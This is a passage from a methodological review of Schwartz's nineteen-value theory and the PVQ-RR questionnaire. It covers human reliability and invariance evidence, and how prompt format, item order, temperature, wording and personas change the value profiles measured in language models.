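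Benevolence shows a similar pattern, but probably for a different reason. It was unrelated to age in the earlier sample (−0.01), while in the newer sample age correlated at −0.26 with benevolence–dependability and at 0.03 with benevolence–caring. The PVQ-40 has almost no items about dependability, so the earlier result mainly reflects caring rather than an average of the two.

### Do nineteen values predict more than ten?

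Schwartz and colleagues also compared how well ten and nineteen values predicted two beliefs across all 15 samples:

| Belief | Variation explained with ten values | Variation explained with nineteen values |
|---|---|---|
| "It is hard to get ahead in life without lots of money" | 14.3% | 16.5% |
| "Homosexual couples should have the same rights as married couples" | 13.0% | 15.3% |

The models for the second belief also included gender. The team correctly describes these gains as about 15% and 18% more explained variation, but in absolute terms each is only a little over two percentage points. The gains are unlikely to be due to chance, because with about 6,000 respondents, an irrelevant extra predictor would add less than 0.02 percentage points on average.

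The finer scores were more helpful in showing which part of a value mattered. Of the ten values, power was the strongest predictor of the belief about money. When the researchers split it, power–resources became the strongest predictor and power–dominance added nothing significant. This is unsurprising, since one power–resources item is about the importance of being wealthy. For the belief about equal rights, societal security predicted opposition but personal security added nothing significant, as in the immigration study.

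To check that every split was useful, the team compared how neighbouring values correlated with 22 other variables, such as age, attitudes and religious practice. Every value differed significantly from its neighbours on at least two of them. For instance, agreement that war is sometimes the only solution to international problems correlated at 0.21 with societal security and 0.03 with personal security. The researchers picked comparisons where they expected differences, so the reported differences are probably larger than typical ones, but each went in the predicted direction in at least 13 samples.

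These tests covered beliefs and background characteristics, and the 2012 paper says there was no evidence yet on behaviour. Hanel, Litzellachner and Maio (2018), in *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models*, came closer by asking students about their prosocial behaviour, mental health and environmental behaviour. The PVQ-RR predicted all three better than two rival measures of values. However, the rivals came from other theories, so the study doesn't show whether nineteen Schwartz values predict behaviour better than ten.

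It also illustrates a drawback of fine scoring. Its main analysis had 236 respondents, and in a sample of that size, nineteen purely random scores would explain about 8% of the variation in any outcome on average, while four would explain less than 2%.

*Applying the Refined Values Theory to Past Data* (2013) reanalysed older PVQ-40 answers from 7,352 people in 13 countries and found several, but not all, of the narrower values. Examples from 14 countries showed that using these values can improve prediction.

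### The 49-group study

The strongest evidence for the nineteen values comes from Schwartz and Cieciuch, who collected PVQ-RR answers from 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups between 2017 and 2020. Their study tested the values on new samples, which the 2012 study had not done.

The broader values were more reliable on average, but some of the nineteen values had weak scores that can't be seen in the averages. Fifteen of the nineteen had an alpha above 0.60 in at least 41 groups, while self-direction–thought did in 35, achievement in 27, security–personal in 16 and humility in only 4. Achievement is scored from the same three items at ten values, so its reliability doesn't improve until researchers combine it with power. All four higher-order values had an alpha above 0.70 in every group.

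Schwartz and Cieciuch used factor analysis to test whether people distinguished the refined values within each higher-order value. The values within self-transcendence separated well almost everywhere, and those within openness to change and conservation did so in more than 80% of groups. The three values within self-enhancement (achievement and the two kinds of power) met all the standards in only 22 of the 49 groups until the researchers adjusted the model. The model tended to fit worse in less developed countries. Schwartz and Cieciuch suggest that people facing scarcity may have less reason to distinguish between kinds of self-interest.

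On the map of all groups combined, the nineteen values appeared in exactly the order the theory predicts, including benevolence and universalism, which had swapped places in all 15 samples in 2012. The maps for individual groups mostly resembled the combined one, but those for Ecuador, Ghana and the Philippines clearly differed from it on one of the two dimensions.

The study also gives the closest thing to human norms for the PVQ-RR. The table shows the median of the groups' average centred scores and the range of the middle half of the groups.

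| Refined value | Median | Middle half of groups |
|---|---|---|
| Benevolence–caring | 0.79 | 0.56 to 0.89 |
| Benevolence–dependability | 0.73 | 0.55 to 0.91 |
| Self-direction–action | 0.60 | 0.47 to 0.73 |
| Self-direction–thought | 0.58 | 0.39 to 0.70 |
| Universalism–concern | 0.50 | 0.38 to 0.67 |
| Universalism–tolerance | 0.37 | 0.18 to 0.51 |
| Security–societal | 0.32 | 0.13 to 0.44 |
| Security–personal | 0.28 | 0.22 to 0.37 |
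| Hedonism | 0.23 | 0.09 to 0.48 |
| Achievement | 0.08 | −0.05 to 0.28 |
| Face | 0.05 | −0.11 to 0.20 |
| Universalism–nature | −0.11 | −0.24 to 0.09 |
| Stimulation | −0.11 | −0.29 to 0.01 |
| Conformity–interpersonal | −0.16 | −0.34 to 0.04 |
| Humility | −0.21 | −0.33 to −0.10 |
| Conformity–rules | −0.26 | −0.46 to −0.12 |
| Tradition | −0.72 | −0.94 to −0.33 |
| Power–resources | −1.33 | −1.59 to −0.99 |
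| Power–dominance | −1.40 | −1.56 to −1.11 |

These ranges describe group averages, and individuals vary much more. For tradition, the middle half of the groups spans about 0.6 points. Individual scores in the 2012 data had a standard deviation of 1.12, so the middle half of individuals would span about 1.5 points if the scores followed a bell curve. A respondent can therefore fall well outside the table's range without being unusual.

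### Which comparisons between groups are valid

If one translation of an item about tradition sounds more pious than another, average scores will differ between two countries whose people care equally about tradition. Psychologists check for this by testing measurement invariance, which has three levels. At the configural level, the same items belong to the same values in every group. At the metric level, each item is also equally closely tied to its value in every group, so researchers can compare how values correlate with other things. At the scalar level, people with equally strong values also give the same answers on average, whichever group they belong to. Researchers can safely compare average scores only at this level.

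Schwartz and Cieciuch found metric invariance across the 49 groups for three of the higher-order sets, and came close to it for self-enhancement after adjusting the model. None of the four sets showed scalar invariance. They conclude that researchers can compare correlations and the order of priorities across the groups, but comparisons of average scores may be biased. They therefore advise against treating the medians as strict norms.

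The result partly depends on how strict the test is. *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test* (Cieciuch, Davidov and colleagues, 2014) used data from eight of the countries in the 2012 study. The standard test, which requires exact equality, had supported scalar invariance for 10 of the 19 values. A newer test that tolerates small differences supported it for all 19.

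*The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 9,590 people in China, most of them aged 20 or younger, using the PVQ-RR. Alpha ranged from 0.47 (humility, again the lowest) to 0.81 for the nineteen values, and from 0.83 to 0.90 for the four. The circle broadly matched the theory, although some values were in different positions. Societal security was the most important of the nineteen values, but it is seventh in the table above. The two power values were last, as they are in most places.

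### The case for coarser scores

The PVQ-21 is little more than a third as long as the PVQ-RR, which makes it easier to fit into a large survey, but it can't fully support even ten values. Cieciuch and colleagues report that several studies of its European Social Survey data could distinguish only seven and had to merge some neighbouring pairs. Some of the ten scores calculated from the PVQ-21 measure nearly the same thing. *Value priorities and value conflicts in patients with mental disorders*, a German study, merged tradition and conformity and reported nine scores. The merged scale still had the lowest alpha, at 0.60.

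Coarser scores are usually more reliable, but the choice of questionnaire matters at least as much. Schwartz and Cieciuch give average alphas for ten values of 0.76 for the PVQ-RR, 0.64 for the PVQ-40, 0.61 for the SVS and 0.57 for the PVQ-21. The PVQ-RR's nineteen scores have an average alpha of 0.70, so they are more reliable on average than the ten scores from any of the older questionnaires. The figures come from different samples, so small gaps mean little. Higher reliability doesn't guarantee better prediction. The narrower scores predicted both beliefs better in the 2012 study.

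A stronger reason to use ten or four values is that the results can be compared with earlier research. *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, a 2026 review, found 34 articles that had measured Schwartz's values. Fifteen used the SVS, twelve the PVQ-21 and eight the PVQ-40, and none of these questionnaires can score all nineteen values.

Schwartz and colleagues say that two broad groups of values may be enough for a study of growth and self-protection, but that research on stereotypes or environmental behaviour should separate the parts of security and universalism. This is sensible when researchers know in advance which parts might diverge. If they don't, the PVQ-RR is safer because its answers can be scored at every level. Its extra length matters little when the respondent is a language model, though it is a real burden for people.

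### What doesn't carry over to language models

All of these findings rest on differences between people. Personal and societal security count as separate values because some people rate personal security much higher than societal security and others do the reverse. One set of answers from a model contains no such variation, so researchers can't use it to calculate Cronbach's alpha or test whether two values are separate. They can create variation by repeating the questionnaire, changing the persona or comparing many models, but the resulting correlations describe that variation and may not match those found in people.

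Differences between people don't show how any one person changes. Older Italians valued tolerance less than younger ones did, but this could be because they grew up in different times, not because they changed as they aged. Likewise, even if models that score high on one kind of security also score high on the other, changing one model's prompt may not move both scores together.

A model's answers could also be highly reliable for a different reason than people's. Schwartz and Cieciuch noticed that people's answers to some pairs of items, such as two about money, correlated especially strongly because the items were so similar in meaning. A model that responds mainly to wording could answer such items alike and produce a high alpha without a stable priority.

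Researchers also cannot assume that scores have the same consequences for models as for people. A model that rates societal security highly may or may not describe immigration as harmful, and only a test on models can show whether it does. Comparing a model's average scores with human ones requires scalar invariance, which did not hold even across the 49 human groups.

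## How the way of asking changes the scores

A researcher can send a language model each questionnaire item in a separate prompt, put all the items in one prompt, or work through them in a conversation. *Exploring the Manifestation of Schwartz’s Basic Human Values in Large Language Models* (Hyland, Newsham and Prince, 2026) compared five formats using the PVQ-RR. The main model was GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, so its value profile is now mostly of historical interest. The comparison is still useful because anyone who gives a model a questionnaire has to choose a format.

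Their prompt, adapted from an earlier study, told the model that its creators had designed it to have "a certain personality style" and asked how well each statement reflected the style the creators wanted. Schwartz instead asks respondents how much a described person is like them, and a model could answer the two questions differently.

Hyland and colleagues first ran the whole questionnaire 700 times to decide how many runs they needed. The averages settled after 150 to 200 runs, and by about 300 their standard errors were below 0.03 for the four values they plotted. They used 300 runs for each format, which makes each average precise but doesn't show whether another format would give the same one.

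### Five formats

Hyland and colleagues scored the answers on nineteen values and calculated Cronbach's alpha for each three-item scale. Following Schwartz and Cieciuch, they counted an alpha of at least 0.60 as acceptable.

| Format | How the model receives the 57 items | Scales with acceptable alpha |
|---|---|---|
| One by one | Each item in a separate prompt, with no memory of the others | 0 of 19 |
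| One-shot | All items in one prompt | 16 of 19 |
| One-shot, shuffled | The same, with the items in random order | 13 of 19 |
| Conversation | One item at a time in the same chat | 15 of 19 |
| Conversation, shuffled | The same, with the items in random order | 15 of 19 |

They chose the one-shot format for the rest of their study partly because it had the most acceptable scales, takes little compute and resembles how people receive a questionnaire. The way alpha works gives a simpler explanation of the one-by-one result than their conclusion that "some surrounding context is important for coherent value-based reasoning".

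### What alpha measures over repeated runs

For a scale of three items,

α = (3/2) × (1 − sum of the three item variances / variance of the items' total)

The variance of the total equals the sum of the item variances plus twice the sum of the covariances between pairs of items. Alpha is therefore high only if the items tend to rise and fall together across respondents. Among people, a high alpha means that those who give a higher-than-average answer to one item about tradition also tend to give higher-than-average answers to the other two.

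When the respondents are 300 runs of one model, alpha shows whether runs with unusually high answers to one item also have unusually high answers to the others. It doesn't show whether the model usually gives the three items similar answers. If a model answered 5, 3 and 1 in half the runs and 4, 2 and 0 in the other half, alpha would be 1.

In the one-by-one format, every answer comes from a separate prompt. The three answers in run 17, for example, are grouped only because the researchers gave them the same number, so nothing can make them rise and fall together. Alpha should therefore be about zero however consistent the model's priorities are. With 300 runs, chance would typically move it by about 0.1 in either direction, and the nineteen published values lie between −0.14 and 0.13. The procedure explains the low alphas, so they aren't evidence of incoherent reasoning.

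Alpha can also be low when answers barely vary, even if the items agree almost perfectly. In the one-shot format, the three scales that failed were universalism–concern, universalism–tolerance and benevolence–dependability, which also had the three highest averages. (The answers seem to be coded from 0 to 5, although the prompt asked for 1 to 6, since one average is 0.00 and none is above 5.00.) Universalism–concern had an average of 5.00, a standard deviation of 0.07 and an alpha of −0.01. Those figures fit a model that gave the top answer 896 times out of 900 and an answer one point lower in four separate runs.

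In the conversation format, universalism–tolerance got the top answer every time. Its alpha is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero, so the scale doesn't count as acceptable. If a model always gave identical answers, none of the nineteen scales would count as acceptable. Humility, the least reliable scale in surveys of people, reached an acceptable alpha of 0.71 in the one-shot format.

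High alphas are also hard to interpret, because when all the items are in one prompt, each answer can depend on the ones before it. A low answer to the first item about money, for example, may make a low answer to the second more likely. The published standard deviations suggest that something like this happened. The one for face fell from 1.65 when items came one by one to 0.53 in the one-shot format, and those for seven other values fell to roughly half. These figures seem to describe individual answers, because averages of three independent answers couldn't vary by as much as 1.65 on this scale. They therefore include differences between a value's three items, which probably received much more similar answers when they were in the same prompt.

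The one-shot answers may still be right, since people also remember what they have just answered, and related items may help clarify what a question means. But an alpha of 0.9 could come from a stable priority, from a tendency to appear consistent that the model learned from human writing, or from a chance early answer that influenced the later ones, and we can't tell which from alpha alone.

### Other kinds of respondent and reliability

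Alpha has a different meaning when each respondent is a different model. A high alpha then means that models that score higher than others on one item also tend to score higher on related items, which can happen even if each item is given in a separate prompt. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports alphas of this kind, from 0.93 to 0.97, for a questionnaire written for language models.

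Scores can also reflect a habit of choosing high numbers. In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) gave 56 models, including versions of GPT-5.4 and Claude, personality and risk-taking measures. Some of these contain reverse-keyed items, on which agreement indicates less of the trait. Someone who agrees with "I worry about things" should disagree with "I keep my cool", but a respondent who habitually chooses high numbers will agree with both.

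Average answers to the ordinary and reversed items for neuroticism correlated at −0.82 across people, as expected, but at +0.68 across models. Meyer and colleagues estimate that a general tendency to answer towards one end of the scale accounts for 81–90% of the differences between models on five personality traits, compared with 9–16% among people. The models' alphas reached 0.85 to 0.96 on measures with few or no reversed items, but fell to around zero or below on balanced measures. The pattern was the same whether or not models could see earlier items. The tendency was weaker in the most capable models but didn't disappear.

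Schwartz's portraits all describe someone who considers something important, so the PVQ-RR has no reversed items. Meyer and colleagues didn't test values, but the same problem could easily arise here. If some runs or models give higher answers than others to every item, all nineteen alphas rise. Centring removes this difference from the profile, but it doesn't affect alphas calculated from the original answers, and the Hyland study appears to report alphas of that kind. Recalculating alpha from centred answers would be a simple check.

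Psychologists distinguish three kinds of reliability, and *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) adapts them to models. Internal consistency, which alpha measures, is how well answers to items on the same subject agree. Test–retest reliability is how well answers agree when the same prompt is repeated, and parallel-forms reliability is how well they agree when the prompt is reworded without changing its meaning. A model can do well on one and badly on another. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, found that alphas above 0.8 are common on personality tests with fixed answer options, but that agreement between versions of a prompt is often low.

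Newer models differ a lot in how much their answers vary between runs. In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026), models answered two survey questions ten times for each of 340 simulated people. The researchers measured agreement between runs with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when the runs agree perfectly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.97 to 0.98 on both questions, while GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.60 and 0.77. For a study of value drift, this measure is more useful than Cronbach's alpha because it shows how much a model's answers change when nothing else changes.

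### Item order

Shuffling the items lowered several alphas in the Hyland study. Benevolence–caring fell from 0.75 to 0.39 in the one-shot format and from 0.96 to 0.59 in conversation. Hyland and colleagues attribute the decline to related items no longer being next to each other. That explanation requires the items to have been adjacent before shuffling, but they report that the unshuffled versions used the "canonical order", and Schwartz's standard order spreads the three items of each value through the questionnaire.

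Shuffling the items has a more serious effect on the averages. In the one-shot format, it raised the two kinds of self-direction by almost 0.8 points, stimulation by 0.8 and hedonism by 1.0, on a scale that spans five points. All four belong to openness to change, so the increase is just as visible when the scores are grouped into four values as when they are split into nineteen. Combining the published averages, without face and humility, puts openness ahead of conservation by 0.22 points in the one-shot format and by 0.93 when the items are shuffled. Of the five formats, only the unshuffled conversation puts conservation ahead, by 0.22. Openness leads by 0.50 in the shuffled conversation and by 0.28 when the items are asked one by one.

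A researcher who used only that format might report that GPT-4o-mini favours order and tradition over independence, but each of the other four formats would have suggested the opposite. Three hundred more runs wouldn't have corrected the mistake, because every run would have used the same format and order.

### Temperature, pronouns and model

Hyland and colleagues next kept the one-shot format and changed one setting at a time, with 300 runs per change. The original settings were a temperature of 1 and gender-neutral wording. They used t-tests, which divide a difference by its standard error, with a Bonferroni correction.

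| Change | Values that differed significantly |
|---|---|
| Temperature 0.5 | 8 of 19 |
| Temperature 0.7 | 3 of 19 |
| Temperature 1.5 | 2 of 19 |
| Feminine wording | 8 of 19 |
| Masculine wording | 5 of 19 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo instead of GPT-4o-mini | 14 of 19 |

With this many runs, even a difference of about 0.13 points can be statistically significant, so the number of significant results is a poor guide to the size of the effects. The tests also appear to use uncentred scores, so a general shift towards higher answers could count as a change in many values at once.

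Raising the temperature from 0.5 to 1.5 increased the average standard deviation of the answers from 0.41 to 0.63, as expected. Higher temperatures can also shift an average that is close to the end of the scale. Only universalism–concern and universalism–tolerance differed significantly at 1.5, and both fell. Their averages had been at or near 5, so extra randomness could do little except lower them.

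The questionnaire still needs repeating at a temperature of zero. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) notes that small rounding differences in the computation can still change an answer, and that companies sometimes update a model without announcing it. It recommends recording the exact model version and testing several wordings with the same meaning.

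The effect of pronouns is harder to explain. Both masculine and feminine wording lowered power–dominance compared with neutral wording (t = −11.5 and −8.2), but neither significantly changed power–resources, so a single power score would obscure which part clearly changed. Feminine wording also raised both kinds of self-direction, stimulation and hedonism, so a single score for openness to change would show this effect well. Hyland and colleagues suggest that the model may predict different answers from men and women, or may align itself with one gender, but also that any small change to the text might have had a similar effect. Testing small wording changes unrelated to gender would have helped to separate these explanations.

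Changing the model had the largest effect. GPT-3.5-turbo scored much higher than GPT-4o-mini on societal security (t = 29.5), tradition and both kinds of power. It scored lower on both kinds of self-direction but higher on hedonism and stimulation. The four-value version combines these into one score for openness to change, which would hide part of the difference between the models.

### Ten value personas

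Hyland and colleagues also tested whether they could steer the answers. For each of the ten basic values, they wrote one persona prompt for a person who values it and another for a person who does not, each with three descriptive words. They also added a neutral persona. The model answered the questionnaire 300 times under each of the 21 personas, rating how well each statement reflected the assigned personality.

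Every persona moved its own value in the intended direction compared with the neutral one. This held for all seventeen refined values in the test, which left out face and humility. The personas also affected neighbouring values. Hyland and colleagues plotted the results using linear discriminant analysis, which looks for the combinations of scores that best separate known groups, and found four clusters:

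| Higher-order value | Personas in favour of | Personas against |
|---|---|---|
| Conservation | Conformity, security, tradition | Self-direction, stimulation |
| Openness to change | Self-direction, stimulation, hedonism | Conformity, tradition |
| Self-enhancement | Power | Benevolence, universalism |
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence, universalism | Power |

The clusters follow Schwartz's circle closely. A persona that rejects stimulation answers much like one that values tradition, even though its prompt doesn't mention tradition. The four-value scores therefore capture much of these prompts' effect, but not all of it, because each pair of personas for and against the same value was clearly separated, and so were some personas within a cluster.

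The result is more surprising because some of the words describing the personas are very odd. The researchers selected them from Schwartz's lists and a dictionary database by automatic similarity. The hedonism persona is "characterised by moral philosophy, ethical motive, sexual activity", and the persona against power by "weakness, knowledge, fairy". Most personas worked anyway, perhaps because the name of the value affected the answers more than the descriptive words did. The persona against achievement, described with the words "state, incapable, stupid", gave almost every item one of the two lowest answers, and the researchers call it unsuccessful.

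The results for security depend on the comparison as well as the prompt. After centring, the persona that values security scored above the human median on personal security and below it on societal security. A single security score would have averaged these opposite results. The persona that rejects security also scored above the human median on personal security, and Hyland and colleagues suggest that the prompt may not have worked. Yet it scored far below the neutral persona on personal security (t = −99). It may have given low answers to most items, so that even a low answer about personal safety was above its own average.

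These results show that GPT-4o-mini could play people with different values, but not which values it had without a persona. Hyland and colleagues describe the profiles as simulations.

### One change of format at three resolutions

The study compares the formats only at nineteen values, but its published averages are enough to calculate scores for ten and four. The calculations below compare the one-shot format with the ordinary conversation. They use a single older model and one prompt, so they illustrate how the number of values can affect the comparison, but not how often it does.

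The average score across all items rose from 3.30 in the one-shot format to 3.64 in conversation. The table shows centred changes, calculated after subtracting each format's average from its scores. The basic values are calculated using Schwartz and Cieciuch's rule, which leaves out face and humility.

| Basic value | Change in each refined value | Change in the basic value |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Thought −0.21, action −0.05 | −0.13 |
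| Stimulation | +0.12 | +0.12 |
| Hedonism | +0.06 | +0.06 |
| Achievement | +0.12 | +0.12 |
| Power | Dominance −0.33, resources +0.06 | −0.13 |
| Security | Personal −0.07, societal +1.15 | +0.54 |
| Tradition | +1.18 | +1.18 |
| Conformity | Rules +0.29, interpersonal −0.49 | −0.10 |
| Benevolence | Caring −0.34, dependability −0.25 | −0.29 |
| Universalism | Concern −0.34, nature −0.49, tolerance −0.29 | −0.37 |
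| None | Face +0.34, humility −0.47 | Not scored |

In conversation, the model's score for obeying rules (conformity–rules) rose and its score for not upsetting people (conformity–interpersonal) fell. These changes largely cancelled out, so conformity as a whole hardly moved. Sampling error is unlikely to explain the two changes. Based on the published standard deviations, the standard error of any centred change is at most about 0.12, even if all the errors combined in the worst possible way. Under the same worst-case assumption, the change in conformity–rules is about three standard errors and the change in conformity–interpersonal about five.

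Security misleads in another way. Its rise of 0.54 comes entirely from societal security, and personal security fell slightly.

Universalism and benevolence fell only relative to other values, because the model gave higher answers to many other items in conversation. Before centring, their five refined values averaged 4.77 in both formats, and universalism–concern was already at its maximum of 5.00.

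At four values, the result depends on where face and humility go:

| Convention | Openness minus conservation, one-shot | Openness minus conservation, conversation | Squared change kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both left out (Rahman and colleagues) | 0.22 | −0.22 | 34% |
| Face in conservation, humility in self-transcendence (Schwartz and Cieciuch) | 0.44 | 0.02 | 42% |
| Face in self-enhancement, humility in conservation (*Personal Values and Psychological Well-Being Among Emerging Adults*) | 0.02 | −0.27 | 24% |
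| Both in conservation (*The Complexities of “Minding the Gap”*) | 0.23 | −0.06 | 27% |

Conservation overtook openness to change under three of the four conventions and stayed just behind under the fourth. Several of these gaps are close to zero, so the change in the gap is more reliable than the order of the two values. Conservation gained roughly 0.3 to 0.4 points relative to openness under every convention. Self-enhancement fell by 0.05 when face was excluded and rose by 0.05 when it was included, and sampling error could explain either change.

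The last column applies the split of squared change described earlier to all nineteen values. Tradition and societal security account for 65% of the total, and the best four-value convention keeps less than half of the total. At ten values, Schwartz and Cieciuch's rule keeps 64%, mostly because it scores tradition separately and so preserves its large rise. If humility counts towards tradition, as it partly does in the PVQ-40, humility's fall offsets much of that rise and the share drops to 37%. Counting humility this way changes the share more than going from ten values to four does under Schwartz and Cieciuch's rule.

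The two formats look much more alike when compared by rank correlation. The orderings correlate at 0.91 with nineteen values and 0.93 with ten (0.90 if humility is counted under tradition). With four values, the correlation is 0.80 when conservation moves above openness and 1 when it doesn't. Reporting only the 0.91 could make the profile seem stable, even though societal security moved from fourteenth place to a tie for fifth.

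## Value profiles of models at each resolution

Studies that profile models usually use one way of asking and report which values score highest. Most conclude that models rate the welfare of all people highly and power low. But people also rate power lowest, so it matters whether a model's power score is low compared with its other scores or with people's scores. The studies differ on this and on how many values they score.

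### Nineteen values

In August 2023, Hadar-Shoval, Asraf and colleagues gave the PVQ-RR to Google's Bard, Anthropic's Claude 2, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 (*Assessing the Alignment of Large Language Models With Human Values*, 2024). These models are now obsolete, so their profiles are mainly of historical interest. The researchers were concerned with mental health care, where a counsellor's values can affect the advice. They gave each model the whole questionnaire ten times, in separate browser tabs with default settings, and averaged the answers.

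They assumed that models have no values of their own and need a prompt to make them answer as if they did. Their prompt, almost the same as the one Hyland and colleagues later used, asked how well each portrait reflected the personality style "the creators wanted you to have". The scores may therefore reflect what a model has learned about its developer's intentions. For example, a company that advertises a helpful and harmless assistant presumably doesn't want one that likes giving orders. A second version of the prompt gave very similar answers, but it changed only the sentence structure and a few words.

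The researchers then compared each model's nineteen centred scores with the medians of the 49 human groups:

| Values | Models compared with the human median |
|---|---|
| Universalism | All four higher |
| Self-direction | All higher except GPT-3.5 |
| Achievement, power, face | All four lower |
| Security | All lower, except GPT-3.5 on societal security |
| Benevolence, conformity | Some higher, some lower |

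Where all four models agreed, one of them sometimes fell just short of statistical significance.

The published heat map shows t values instead of differences, so a dark cell can mean that a model's score is far from people's scores, or only that the model answered consistently. If a model's scores have a standard deviation of 0.2 across ten runs, a difference of about 0.16 is significant. A model that scored 0.15 on societal security would then be significantly below the human median of 0.32, but still within the middle half of the human groups.

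In *Embedded values-like shape ethical reasoning of large language models*, Hadar-Shoval, Asraf and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison in November 2023 with the same four models and twenty runs each. All four again scored above the human median on universalism. But GPT-3.5 scored above the median on power, after scoring below it in August. An unannounced update or differences between sessions could explain the reversal. Either way, it was already too general in 2023 to conclude that models score low on power.

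A similar overall profile appeared in nine models in February 2025. In *Research*, an article for *Harvard Business Review*, Loewen-Colón, Heblich and Birkenbach (2025) used the PVQ-RR to compare models such as ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Gemini. The models generally favoured universal and prosocial values, but differed on benevolence, self-direction and following rules. In *The Culture Clash with AI Bots*, a Smith School of Business interview, Loewen-Colón said that Mistral, Claude and DeepSeek put more weight on rules, while Grok and Llama scored much higher on self-direction in thought and action. He suggested the first three for work where rules matter, such as medicine, and the other two for brainstorming. He warned that developers update their models often and that the same prompt can produce different answers.

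This advice depends on scores for the nineteen values. Suppose one model scores a point higher than another on conformity–rules and the same on everything else. Ignoring the small effect of centring, the difference shrinks to half a point for conformity at ten values and a fifth of a point for conservation at four. If the model instead scores a point higher on both kinds of self-direction, the difference is still a point for self-direction at ten values and half a point for openness to change at four, when that includes hedonism.

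### Ten values

Hadar-Shoval and colleagues scored their August answers at all three resolutions, but used the ten basic values to check reliability and tell the models apart. Cronbach's alpha ranged from 0.74 for tradition to 0.97 for stimulation. They calculated alpha over all 40 runs together, so differences between the four models probably account for much of this consistency.

Tradition's lower alpha may come from how they scored it. They tested each value with a factor model. With only three items, such a model has no degrees of freedom, so its fit can't be tested. The model for tradition had eight degrees of freedom, so it must have included more than the PVQ-RR's three tradition items. The extra items were probably those for humility, which the PVQ-40 also mixes with tradition.

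To tell the models apart, they used linear discriminant analysis, which Hyland and colleagues later used for personas. One combination of the ten values accounted for 78% of the differences between the models, and a second for another 21%. These differences may still be small, because repeated runs of one model are so similar that even a small constant difference can separate two models. Four scores might have separated the models as well as ten did, since the averages of four models can differ along at most three dimensions.

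Value profiles looked very different in language models older than today's chatbots. Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2024), in *AI Psychometrics*, tested six such English-language models, including BART and DeBERTa. They had each model estimate how likely it was that a portrait implied each possible answer, rather than asking it for a rating, and converted the probabilities into scores for ten values.

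Most of the six models scored low on most values. DistilRoBERTa scored relatively high only on hedonism, stimulation and, to some extent, benevolence, while DeBERTa scored high on achievement. The male and female versions of the questionnaire gave mostly similar results. The largest difference was in DeBERTa's achievement score, which was higher on the male version. The models did not share a preference for universalism, which suggests that the now familiar profile comes from how companies train chatbots rather than from the questionnaire, but the methods are too different to be sure.

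Ten-value profiles of newer models are harder to compare with these. *STONIC* used the PVQ-40 on 35 configurations of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. It left out closed models because it also analysed the models' internal states, according to *GYROval*. *Do LLMs Have Values?* includes closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6, but infers the ten values from opinion questions in the World Values Survey.

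Universalism no longer leads in those results. Of the twelve closed models in the study's main table, nine have stimulation as their top value and only four have universalism in their top three. Claude Opus 4.6 has achievement first, followed by stimulation and conformity. The difference is more likely to come from the method than from a change in newer models, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o also have stimulation first. The same scoring ranks power second among people worldwide, whereas Schwartz's questionnaires put it last almost everywhere. Power's low ranking is one of the best-established findings about people, so the method's failure to reproduce it makes its results weak evidence about models.

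### Four values

Segerer (2025), in *Cultural Value Alignment in Large Language Models*, gave the PVQ-40 to Gemini 2.0, ChatGPT 4o and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1. Segerer expected DeepSeek to reflect a collectivist culture by showing more self-transcendence and less self-enhancement than the other two. Segerer used ordinal regression to estimate how the odds of a higher rating depend on the model and on the higher-order value an item measures.

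The odds of a higher rating were about 3.5 times as great for self-transcendence as for openness to change, with no clear difference between DeepSeek and the other models. For Gemini and ChatGPT, self-enhancement was not clearly lower than openness. DeepSeek's odds of a higher rating on self-enhancement were a further 88% lower, with a 95% interval from 9% to more than 99%. The study therefore supports the direction of this difference but gives almost no information about its size.

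Self-transcendence also comes first and self-enhancement last in the human medians, so the high ranking of self-transcendence doesn't distinguish these models from people. Models may still differ from people in how large the gaps between values are, but showing that requires a comparison with human scores, which this study doesn't include.

DeepSeek's comments on its ratings suggest that it also scores low on self-enhancement because it describes itself as having no personal ambitions. On one portrait it wrote, "As an AI, I don't have personal goals, ambitions," and denied wanting to impress others. Gemini also denied wanting to impress others, but it treated good performance as a kind of success and answered "a little like me". Segerer acknowledges that DeepSeek tends to avoid presenting itself as someone who seeks power or advancement, rather than simply rejecting those values.

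The same habit could lower its answers about pleasure and excitement, which may be why DeepSeek was also well below the others on openness. Other researchers could test this by calculating scores for ten values from Segerer's original answers, which are online. If the explanation is right, DeepSeek should be low on hedonism and stimulation but closer to the others on self-direction.

Another problem with the cultural explanation is that a low score on power or achievement can't distinguish Western liberalism from Chinese collectivism. Hadar-Shoval and colleagues interpreted high universalism and low power as signs of modern Western liberalism, while Segerer interpreted DeepSeek's low self-enhancement as a sign of Chinese collectivism. Societal security would be a better test, because it was the most important of the nineteen values in the Chinese survey by Wang and colleagues. Segerer found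 that the three models were fairly similar on conservation, but that average could hide a high score for societal security.

### Which findings depend on the number of values

The table shows how combining the nineteen scores affects the main findings. The last row assumes that the models differ only on rules.

| Finding at nineteen values | At ten values | At four values |
|---|---|---|
| Universalism higher than in people | Remains visible | Depends on benevolence too |
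| Power lower than in people | Remains visible | Depends on achievement too |
| Face lower than in people | Disappears | Depends on where face goes |
| GPT-3.5 an exception on societal security only | Disappears into security | Disappears into conservation |
| Some models higher on following rules | Half the difference remains | A fifth remains |

The most dependable findings are that models score high on universalism and low on power, though GPT-3.5 is an exception on power. High self-transcendence is less informative because it combines universalism with benevolence, on which the 2023 models' scores differed. People rank benevolence–caring first among the nineteen values, whereas GPT-4o-mini's three highest scores in Hyland and colleagues' one-shot results were universalism–concern, universalism–tolerance and benevolence–dependability. A model may therefore differ from people mainly in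 putting strangers' welfare ahead of care for those close to it, which a single self-transcendence score can't show.

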